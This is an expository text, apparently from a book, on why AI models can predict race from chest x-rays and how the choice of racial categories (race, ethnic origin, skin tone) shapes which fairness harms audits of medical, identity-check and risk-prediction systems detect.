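A model that learns to predict a label will use anything in the image that correlates with it. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that were supposed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 but had learned to recognise which hospital an x-ray came from. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it worked here because some hospitals had more sick patients than others. Hospitals are not biological kinds, so a model's ability to recognise a category from images does not show that the category is biological.

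Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, trained models to predict several facts about patients from the same images. The models predicted race with an AUC of 0.99. For about 84% of images, they also correctly identified whether the person was an emergency patient, an inpatient or an outpatient, probably helped by some types being much more common than others. But they identified the right category of body mass index for only 48%. The models predicted an administrative status more accurately than a bodily measurement, so how easily a model can predict a label is a poor guide to whether the label is biological.

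Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, deliberately created a shortcut for predicting race. Models could predict sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but race rather badly. The researchers selected training videos so that, for example, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. In such a group, a model that recognised sex perfectly but had no other information about race could label every man white and every woman not white, and be right 80% of the time.

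The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on how unevenly the researchers mixed the sexes or age groups. Changing the racial mix had little effect on how well models predicted sex or age. This is good evidence that race prediction can depend on other traits, but it doesn't show that the same thing happened with chest x-rays, where the AUC was much higher.

As with genetic clusters, the researchers choose the number of groups, and a model learns whatever labels they give it. If a Florida hospital recorded Marisol, the hypothetical Dominican immigrant, as Black and one in Santo Domingo did not, models trained at the two hospitals would learn different labels for the same x-ray.

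### Shades of grey, machine settings and camera position

Burns and colleagues tested how much a model's ability to predict race depends on the shapes in an x-ray. They recorded only what share of each image had each shade of grey, discarding where each shade appeared. Across 298,827 chest x-rays, the best model distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77.

So part of the signal remains even when no anatomy is visible. The cause could still be bodily, because bone and thick tissue absorb more x-rays and change the mix of greys. Burns and colleagues suggest that their model may have detected something like obesity. The mix of greys also depends on the machine, so they repeated the test with one model of scanner, one voltage and a narrow range of exposures. Models given the full image still reached 0.99.

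Camera position is another possible clue. Patients who can stand usually have their chest x-rayed from behind, while those too ill to stand are often x-rayed from the front, in bed. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* reports that, among 112,104 x-rays, those taken from the front were more likely to show common abnormalities. If a hospital x-rays a larger share of its white patients than of its other patients in bed, for example, a model can use the camera position to help guess race.

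Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affect the race that models predict. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe camera position as a major contributor. But camera position is unlikely to be the full explanation. Models could still predict race in Burns and colleagues' controlled test, where most x-rays were probably taken from the front because the scanner was a mobile bedside unit.

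In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the visual clues directly. They built an image generator that could change one feature of an x-ray at a time, then measured how the predicted race changed. The features that mattered included how clearly the bones stood out, the position of the collarbones and the volume of the upper lungs. Each could reflect either the patient's body or the way the x-ray was taken. For example, the position of the collarbones in the image changes with posture and camera angle.

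### What RadDiff found

In *RadDiff* (2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues used AI to describe in words how two sets of x-rays differ. One model writes captions for small samples of images, a second suggests differences, and a third checks the suggestions against the full sets. The researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 x-rays of Asian, Black and white patients, and it identified race correctly about 75% of the time. They then compared x-rays of the white and Asian patients whose race the classifier predicted with the most confidence.

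Many of the differences involved medical care. The white patients more often had breathing tubes and intravenous drug-delivery devices in particular positions. Descriptions of the Asian patients' x-rays often mentioned normal lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely explain how models predict race.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The list for white patients also included hernias and overinflated lungs, which are bodily differences, whatever caused them. The researchers did not balance the classifier's training images for other factors, so white patients might have had more devices because they were older or sicker. They also did not remove the devices from the images to see whether the predictions changed. RadDiff describes images in radiological terms, so if the classifier relies mainly on a feature radiologists have never noticed, RadDiff may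 be unable to describe it.

Bodily differences therefore remain a plausible part of why models can predict race from medical images. These differences could be inherited, or they could come from diet, work, pollution or untreated illness. The dispute over race correction in lung tests involves the same question.

### Detecting race and using it

A model may be able to detect race from a medical image without this affecting its diagnosis, just as a teacher may recognise a pupil's handwriting and still mark the exam fairly. Whether it does affect the diagnosis matters because *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that models more often missed disease in some groups, including Black and Hispanic patients.

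To find out how much a diagnostic model encodes about race, Sutariya and Petersen trained one to recognise diseases in chest x-rays, froze it, and then trained a small add-on to predict race from its internal values. The add-on's AUC was 0.64, compared with about 0.98 when Gichoya and colleagues trained models specifically to predict race from the same collection of x-rays. The studies used different groups and test images, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the diagnostic model kept much less information about race than the images contain.

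Sutariya and Petersen also describe work by Glocker and colleagues (2023), who found small racial differences in diagnostic models' internal representations after accounting for factors such as age and disease. The differences were larger in a general-purpose model. Models trained to detect a single disease encoded about as much information about race as a model trained on everyday photographs, so learning to diagnose disease had apparently not led them to encode race.

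Sutariya and Petersen then tried to remove racial information from the images. They blacked out everything except the lungs and nearby tissue, cropped the image to a box around the lungs, or evened out the contrast. The table gives results for x-rays from a second hospital.

| Method | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Average racial gap in diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
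| Blacking out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Evening out contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

They recommend cropping because it reduced racial encoding with almost no loss of accuracy, though at the first hospital it reduced neither the encoding nor the gap in diagnosis. Blacking out removed the most racial information but did not narrow the gap. Evening out the contrast did narrow it, even though no racial information was removed. Four results are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that hiding race from a model does not reliably make its diagnoses fairer.

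Some evidence suggests that models do use race as a shortcut. MIT News (2024) describes a study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues in which the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest fairness gaps. This is only a correlation, however, and something else about those models could have caused both.

### Errors at a shared threshold

A diagnostic model usually gives each x-ray a score and reports disease if the score is above a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50, and everyone in group B scores 15 points lower than a matching person in group A.

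| | Scores of sick patients | Scores of healthy patients | Sick patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80, 70, 55 | 60, 40, 20 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Group B | 65, 55, 40 | 45, 25, 5 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The model ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.89. But it misses disease only in group B and raises false alarms only in group A.

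Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that real models often behave this way. They tested 117 chest x-ray models on patients from two US hospitals. None had a statistically significant racial gap in AUC at either hospital, but the false alarm rate differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 x-rays without the disease at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

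Fewer false alarms often came with more missed disease. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the models typically raised false alarms for 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of white patients, but detected disease in 50% of Hispanic patients who had it and 70% of white patients who did.

The study does not show that the models rank patients of every race equally well. At the first hospital, a gap in AUC generally had to exceed about 0.08 to be statistically significant, even before correction for the number of tests. The median observed gap was 0.06, and gaps below the threshold could still be real.

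The table also doesn't show whether the models used race. A model that detected race and subtracted 15 points from everyone in group B would produce exactly this pattern. So would a model that didn't use race but gave lower scores to x-rays taken from behind, if more people in group B could stand for that kind of x-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age with the same camera position, and 88 of the 117 models still had significant gaps in false alarms, so age and camera position cannot explain all of the gaps.

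Balancing the races in the data used to train the image-processing part of the model did not reduce the gap. The gap appeared even when that part was untrained and had random settings. The cause may therefore lie in the patients, the images or the final step of training. Whatever the cause, a hospital could reduce the gap by setting a separate threshold for each race, but this would make race an input to the diagnosis. Lotter instead reduced the gap in missed disease by setting a threshold for each camera position.

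### Changing the racial signal in an image

The most direct way to test whether a diagnosis uses race is to change the racial signal in an x-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes. *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this, based on counterfactual fairness.

1. Convert a patient's x-ray into a compact numerical code.
2. Remove as much information about race from the code as possible.
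3. Generate Asian, Black and white versions of the x-ray from the code.
4. Run the diagnostic model on each version and test whether its answers differ.

A separate race classifier identified the intended race in 89–94% of the generated images. In simulated data, where the researchers knew how much each model depended on the sensitive attribute, the method flagged 96% of models that depended on it heavily, but also 22% of those that depended on it little or not at all. On real x-rays the rates were about 96% and 15%, but these figures are less convincing because the researchers had to use their own generated images to decide which models were biased.

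This method comes closer than the other studies to measuring the use of race. But the generator may change anything correlated with race in its training data, including bone, body build, camera position and medical devices. It might also change signs of the disease. If a diagnosis changes, we know that the model responded to something associated with race, but not whether it was biological.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

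If inherited anatomy explains most of the signal, models should still predict race when patients are matched on age, build and health, and imaged in the same way on the same machine. The models should also work in other countries, and their scores should follow genetic ancestry even among people who report the same race. If inherited anatomy doesn't explain most of the signal, accuracy should fall towards chance as researchers match patients more closely, and fall further in countries where race is related differently to income, illness and medical care.

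The existing results do not clearly favour the biological or the social explanation. Chest x-ray models work across US hospitals and on a single type of scanner, which fits the biological explanation better, while the heart ultrasound results fit the social one better. Burns and colleagues suggest a new study with images planned in advance, using one scanner and one protocol and controlling for body mass index and disease. This would largely remove the effect of camera settings, but not the effect of bodily differences caused by living conditions.

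Comparing full siblings would help separate inherited anatomy from social causes. Siblings usually grow up in similar conditions, but chance gives them slightly different shares of their parents' ancestry. One sister might have 42% African ancestry and another 39%. Researchers could x-ray pairs of siblings in the same way and check whether the one with more African ancestry tends to get a higher "Black" score from the model. If so, inherited anatomy is probably part of the signal. If the scores instead follow differences in the siblings' health, work or medical care, a social explanation becomes more likely.

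Siblings differ only slightly in ancestry, so the study would need very many pairs. They can also look different and be treated differently as a result, so researchers would have to record skin tone too. Even a clear genetic result would show only that x-rays, like DNA, contain traces of ancestry. No published study seems to have tried this design.

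## How the choice of definition decides which harms are measured

Suppose a company tests a program that checks people's identity by comparing a selfie with the photograph on their driving licence. All 1,000 people in the test are who they say they are, but the program wrongly rejects 60 of the 600 White people and 40 of the 400 Asian people. That is 10% of each group, so the racial gap is zero.

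The Asian group contains 200 people whose families come from place A, all with lighter skin, and 200 whose families come from place B, all with darker skin. The program rejects 8 of the 200 with families from A and 32 of the 200 with families from B. Among the White people, it rejects 36 of the 450 with lighter skin and 24 of the 150 with darker skin.

| Comparison | Wrongly rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|
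| By race | White: 60 of 600 (10%); Asian: 40 of 400 (10%) | 0 points |
| By origin, within the Asian group | A: 8 of 200 (4%); B: 32 of 200 (16%) | 12 points |
| By skin tone | Lighter: 44 of 650 (6.8%); darker: 56 of 350 (16%) | 9.2 points |

The company would respond differently to each comparison, although the program made the same 1,000 decisions in every row. After the racial comparison, it would do nothing. After the comparison by origin, it might train the program on more photographs of people from B, but that might not help the 24 darker-skinned White people whom the program also rejected. The comparison by skin tone counts those 24 people, but it groups people from A (4%) with lighter-skinned White people (8%), which hides a difference between them that the two skin tone categories can't explain.

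The racial parity also depends on who took the test. If 300 of the Asian people had come from B and 100 from A, the same error rates would have produced 52 rejections, or 13%. The company could find parity in one city and a racial gap in another using the same software.

### Disparities inside broad racial groups

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in real hospital data, from about 418,000 visits to an emergency department in Boston. Patients could describe themselves with a broad label such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian – Chinese". There were four broad groups and 26 narrower ones, with most of the narrower ones based on country or region of origin.

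One study tested models that predict whether a patient will be admitted to hospital, will die or need intensive care, or will return within three days. It measured accuracy in four ways for each outcome, giving 12 comparisons. In nine of them, accuracy varied more among the narrower groups within a typical broad racial group than among the four broad groups, sometimes more than twice as much.

Brazilian patients, for example, count as White in these data, but the models predicted all three outcomes less well for them than for White patients as a whole. Marisol, the hypothetical Dominican immigrant, would fall into a Dominican category here, so a researcher could separate her results from those of Cuban patients, but not from those of lighter-skinned Dominicans.

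Small groups produce erratic error rates, which could have exaggerated the variation. Movva and colleagues checked this by shrinking the broad groups to about the size of the narrower ones, and the nine comparisons came out the same way. One limitation is that only about 20% of patients gave a narrower label, so the group who wrote just "Asian" probably includes many Chinese and Indian patients. The data also come from a single hospital, so the pattern for any one group may not hold elsewhere.

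Not all of these differences in accuracy are unfair treatment. One of the four measures rises automatically when an outcome is more common, so a model that guesses at random scores about 0.45 in a group where 45% of patients are later admitted and about 0.30 in a group where 30% are. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues more generally that when groups differ in how often they fall ill or in what their symptoms mean, even a model that is the best possible for every group will usually be more accurate for some groups than others. A hospital should therefore treat a gap in accuracy between Korean and Chinese patients as a reason to investigate.

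Movva and colleagues found that group size mostly did not explain the differences. The groups had different admission rates and different illnesses, and the same facts about a patient predicted different outcomes from group to group. For example, the urgency score that nurses assign on arrival predicted death or intensive care differently for different groups within three of the four broad categories, so nurses may be judging some patients' urgency less accurately than others'.

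Researchers can also use software to find the groups, as Benthall and Haynes proposed for segregation. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares 15 groups found this way with 17 defined by recorded facts, including race. The model's accuracy differed significantly from its accuracy for other patients in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded ones. In one discovered group, the model correctly cleared fewer than 2% of the healthy patients. Part of the variation may reflect disease prevalence, which ranged from 8% to 61% across the discovered groups. A discovered group also may not be one that patients or doctors would recognise, which makes it hard to warn the people affected.

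### Testing the same system under two definitions

Few studies apply two definitions of race to the same people and the same system. One of the largest is *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, by Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024). They worked with the US General Services Administration, which wanted to know whether online identity checks would keep some people from using government services. The 3,991 participants reported their race, matched their own skin to the Monk scale, and then photographed themselves and their identity documents for five commercial products.

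The researchers calculated a margin around each product's overall error rate and flagged any group that fell outside it.

- One product wrongly rejected 15.8% of people overall. Its error rates for Black people and for people with the four darkest skin tones were both above the 21.3% limit.
- Another rejected 14.6% overall. Its error rate for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders was unusually low, but no skin tone group fell outside the margin.
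- Two products had no flagged groups.
- The fifth rejected 53.1% of people, which is a serious problem whatever their race.

Race and skin tone led to the same conclusion for the first product, but testing the second by skin tone alone would have missed the difference. The margins were wide, at 4.5 to 8.2 points, so any of the products could have smaller gaps under either definition.

Researchers who measure skin tone also have to decide how many groups to use. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, trained four types of model to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using two image collections. They compared the results for three skin tone groups and for six.

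| Average gap between groups | Three groups | Six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malignant lesions detected | 20.9 points | 28.6 points |
| Share of benign lesions wrongly flagged | 13.6 points | 21.8 points |

Every model had a larger gap with six groups, in both collections. Paxton and colleagues suggest that averaging over broad groups hides real differences, but they acknowledge that a few errors can have a large effect in a small group.

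Chance alone can widen the measured gap between the best and worst groups when researchers divide patients into more groups. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers at every skin tone, and a researcher tests it on 300 patients with cancer. If the researcher divides them into three groups of 100, the miss rates of the best and worst groups will differ by about 5 percentage points on average. With six groups of 50, they will differ by about 11 points, even though the model's true miss rate is the same for every group.

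In *TrustSkin* (2025), which examines software that recognizes emotions from faces, only 52 of the 2,864 test images fell into the dark-skinned group, too few for a precise error rate. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) proposes drawing the boundaries between skin tones to suit the data, because the standard Fitzpatrick groups left some error rates too uncertain to compare. Fitting the boundaries to the data makes the estimates more useful, but two auditors with different data could then mean different things by "dark skin".

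Using race in place of skin tone can matter when researchers study medical sensors. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the reading. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* reports that five devices gave readings 0.6–1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin and the same blood oxygen. If a doctor acts on readings below 92%, a light-skinned patient with a reading of 91% would get help, but an equally ill dark-skinned patient could have a reading of 92.5% and be sent home.

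Many earlier studies had used ethnicity as a substitute for skin tone. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* found that patients who reported different races often had similar measured skin tones. It found no bias by skin tone in its own patients, and suggests that other studies may have found one because they used race. That can't be the whole explanation, because the study of five devices also measured skin tone and found a bias. But a racial comparison could dilute a real effect of pigment by grouping light and dark skin together, or it could make a difference in illness look like an effect of pigment.

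### Which measure reveals the most inequality

One way to choose a definition is to see which one accounts for the most inequality. Howell and Emerson (2017), in *So What "Should" We Use?*, tried this with a US survey from 2006. Contexts' *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality* lists the five schemes they compared:

- the seven categories of the census, which do not include Hispanic
- a version that adds Hispanic
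- five categories: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American
- three ranked categories: Whites, "Honorary Whites" and "Collective Black"
- a skin colour scale that ignores ancestry

The five-category scheme explained the most variation in income, education and self-rated health, and the skin colour scale explained the least. Contexts takes this as a sign that inequality depends on racial group membership, not appearance.

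That conclusion is too strong. A skin colour scale puts a pale Korean American and a pale Irish American in the same position, so it will separate people by income poorly wherever those groups have different average incomes. Darker-skinned Black Americans could still earn less than lighter-skinned ones. The ranking also may not hold for face recognition, because a scheme that separates people well by income could be poor at identifying the people whom face recognition rejects.

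Williams-Baron and Saperstein compared 29 codings of race and found that none was best overall, though two measures together usually worked better than one. Women who identified as Black had a predicted 29.2% chance of having been suspended or expelled from school. When the researchers also accounted for whether interviewers saw each woman as Black, the predicted chance associated with self-identification fell to 21.9%. Part of the disparity therefore seems to be related to how other people saw these women, which a test using only self-reported race could not have detected. The interviewers were not the women's teachers, so their judgements are only a rough guide to what happened at school.

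The choice of measure also changed the size of a disparity. The estimated unemployment rate was about 26% higher for men who identified as Black in 2002 than for men classified as Black under either of two older measures. This may be because the 2002 answers were closer in time to the unemployment data, which covered 2002 to 2006, rather than because the 2002 question was better.

### When the categories change the model

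Racial categories can affect a system before anyone tests it, because they influence whose records its designers use. A designer who compares white with "non-white" defendants might fill the second category with Hispanic people and leave out everyone who is Black. Mickel tried several such choices with the COMPAS data, each time training a simple model to predict reoffending without race as an input. The table shows how often three of the six models wrongly predicted that someone would reoffend.

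| Defendants in the training data | Black | White | Hispanic | Accuracy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 39.7% | 15.2% | 22.8% | 67.8% |
| White and Hispanic | 34.8% | 12.3% | 15.8% | 67.7% |
| Black and Hispanic | 41.6% | 16.9% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed with the choice of categories, but the error rate for Black defendants was almost seven points lower when the model was trained on white and Hispanic defendants than when it was trained on Black and Hispanic ones. A designer who checked only overall accuracy would miss this difference. The error rate was probably lower because the data record more reoffending among Black defendants, so a model trained without them predicts lower risks for everybody.

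Mickel emphasises that accuracy for Hispanic defendants varied almost three times as much as accuracy overall. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the published percentages imply that the test included only about 102 Hispanic defendants, and the best and worst models differed by three correct predictions. The gap between Black and white defendants was much more stable, staying between 21 and 25 points in all six models, so ProPublica's central comparison does not depend on these choices.

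### What each conception brings into view

A researcher's conception of race makes them more likely to measure some harms and overlook others. The table describes tendencies, since a careful researcher can look beyond the test usually used with their conception.

| Conception | Harms it helps to reveal | Harms it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Protected class | Gaps in loans, jobs or bail between legally recognised groups | Gaps within those groups |
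| Social status | Gaps that follow a racial hierarchy; demeaning stereotypes; false claims about biology | Sensor failures and harms to small peoples that do not follow the main hierarchy |
| Observable difference | Sensor failures, colourism, bias against names and accents | Harm based on records of descent, such as caste or parents' birthplace |
| Ethnic origin | Harm to a particular people within a broad racial group | Treatment that depends on how someone looks, whatever their origin |
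| Biological | Tools that work badly for some genetic ancestries | False claims about biology, which may look like good science |

Colourism is discrimination by skin tone, including within a racial group. An image generator could show the right share of Black doctors but give them all light skin. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that uses racial labels to request a mix of people but measures skin tone in the resulting images. The paper does not guarantee that meeting a racial target will produce any particular range of skin tones.

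Bias against names and accents needs a different test, because a skin tone scale cannot be used when the system receives only text or sound. Wang points out that Black-sounding names also indicate gender, so a researcher cannot use them to study race alone. Name-based tests also do not work for every group. Reviewers once asked Wang to repeat a name-based analysis for disability, although names do not indicate disability.

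False biological claims about race are hard to find with the usual methods, because they need not produce any gap in error rates. A chatbot that told every user that Black people have thicker skin would treat Black and white users identically, so it could satisfy both demographic parity and equality of opportunity. To find the harm, a researcher has to read the answers and know that the claim is false. A researcher who believes that races are distinct biological types is less likely to notice.

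Wang explains why harms that depend on the history of one group get less attention. A method that has to work for race, gender, age and disability alike can measure only what they have in common, usually a difference in scores or error rates, so it will miss these harms. For instance, calling a Black colleague "articulate" can imply surprise that a Black person speaks well, but the same word rarely insults a white woman. A test of whether a chatbot treats Asian Americans as foreigners also has no equivalent for gender.

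Generic tests can also find unfairness where there is none. Wang imagines a chatbot that teaches algebra. It should probably give boys and girls the same lessons, but word problems that fit pupils' culture and language can help them learn. A test that required identical lessons for every racial group would count this help as discrimination.

The argument is based on examples, and nobody has counted how many harms researchers miss this way. Wang also accepts that a generic measure is often good enough. A pay gap, for example, is worth measuring for any group.

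### Do rare definitions cause the gaps in measurement?

Fairness papers seldom define race by appearance or ethnic origin, and fairness tests seldom measure colourism or harm to particular ethnic groups. Missing data or the law could cause both, so the first does not necessarily cause the second.

There is a strong case that missing data limits which harms researchers measure. Movva and colleagues could compare Korean with Chinese patients because a large hospital dataset had recently started to include those labels. They call race a social construct but tested for differences by origin, so their theory of race did not determine what they measured. Researchers studying pulse oximeters had good reason to care about skin tone but often had no record of it. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* notes that hospitals do not routinely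 measure pigmentation, so doctors rely on race instead.

Even ordinary racial labels are often missing or wrong. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) cites a New York City health system where 57.9% of 2.5 million patients had no race or ethnicity on record. Among patients who recorded their own, 66.5% gave an answer that differed from their health record. The paper also describes a study of people admitted to two different hospitals. The two hospitals' records usually matched on who was Black or white, but agreement was very low for every other group. A researcher with such data might report only a Black–white comparison for purely practical reasons.

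Rules also affect which harms are measured. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Wang notes that an auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. An audit of 10,000 applicants could therefore exclude 199 Native Americans. Rules can also lead companies to measure more. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* describes a 2026 international standard under which pulse oximeter tests are expected to include a balanced range of skin tones, and a manufacturer can comply without taking a view on what race is.

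However, better data do not guarantee better measurement. The US survey that Williams-Baron and Saperstein used has offered several measures of race for decades, and more than 6,700 articles cite it. Williams-Baron and Saperstein believe that many researchers used the default variable, which comes with every download, but they often had to guess because the articles did not say which measure they used. They also found that researchers often relabelled the variable's "non-Black, non-Hispanic" category as "White". Using the default looks like habit, since the alternatives were available.

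*Gender Shades* built a new collection of faces to compare skin types. How researchers define race can therefore affect which harms they measure, at least when they have the time and money to collect new data.

An experiment could separate these causes, though no one appears to have run it. Several teams would each write down how they define race, then receive the same system and the same records of race, origin and skin tone. If their definitions predicted which comparisons they ran, the choice of definition would be affecting what they measured, because the data and law would be the same for every team.

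### Choosing the definition that shows parity

A company can hide a problem by choosing a definition of race that doesn't reveal it. The company in the opening example could publish a truthful comparison of racial groups that shows no gap, and never mention skin tone.

The more ways an auditor tries of grouping people, the more likely one of them is to show no significant gap, even when a real gap exists. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, an auditor who tries four independent groupings has a 59% chance of finding at least one that shows no significant gap. Groupings overlap in practice, so the real chance would usually be lower, but still well above the 20% chance with a single grouping.

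A critic can abuse the same freedom. Even if a system has no real gaps, each test has a 5% chance of finding one at the usual significance threshold, so someone who tries 20 independent groupings has a 64% chance of finding at least one "bias" to publicise. In Williams-Baron and Saperstein's analysis of depression among men, the number of statistically significant differences depended on the measure of race. The best-fitting measure produced two, while four measures that fitted less well each produced three or more.

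Using the most detailed categories available does not solve this, because it increases the number of comparisons and makes each one less certain. Detailed categories also do not always help reduce disparities. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) describes models trained with Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, as two groups, or as more than ten, including Hmong and Cambodian. The researchers evaluated every model by the largest gap among the detailed groups, and training with the detailed labels did not always make that gap smallest.

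### Stating and justifying the choice

The usual remedy is to make researchers explain their categories. Mickel's questionnaire, called CIRCSheets, goes with a dataset or model and asks:

- which categories the designers used, and why
- who decided each person's category, and from what information
- which country or culture the categories suit
- what happens to multiracial people and to groups, such as Hispanic people, whose members may be of any race
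- what the designers know about the people they are classifying, and whom they consulted

The question about countries matters because the same racial label can refer to different groups in different countries. In Australia, "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people, so an American company that reused an Australian dataset could believe it had tested its product on people of African descent when it had not.

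In health research, Tsalidis and colleagues have similarly proposed that medical AI products carry a label explaining how the developers collected racial data and how reliable those data are. A hospital could then see whether patients had reported their own race or a clerk had guessed it.

Neither proposal has much evidence to support it. Mickel developed the questionnaire in conversation with academics in sociology, Black studies and Latinx studies, but did not test whether it leads anyone to find more harms. Mickel also warns that it will be less useful if people treat it as one more form to fill in. It works best for new data because nobody can document decisions that their makers never recorded, as the attempt to complete one for COMPAS showed.

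A written justification also does not prevent selective reporting. A company could run ten comparisons, choose the one that shows parity, and write an excellent defence of it. Auditors could publish their categories and reasons before they see any results, and then report every comparison they ran. Williams-Baron and Saperstein reported the results for all 29 of their codings and released their code, so other researchers can check whether a different choice would have changed the result.

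For the identity check, a good plan would make skin tone the main comparison, because cameras respond to reflected light. The company would ask participants to match their skin to a scale, and would ask separately about race and family origin. It would commit to reporting all three comparisons with margins of error. It would also say that it expected about 200 people from each Asian origin, enough to detect a gap of 12 percentage points but not one of 3. The company could still announce that White and Asian people had the same error rate, but it would have to publish the 16% rate for people with darker skin alongside it.
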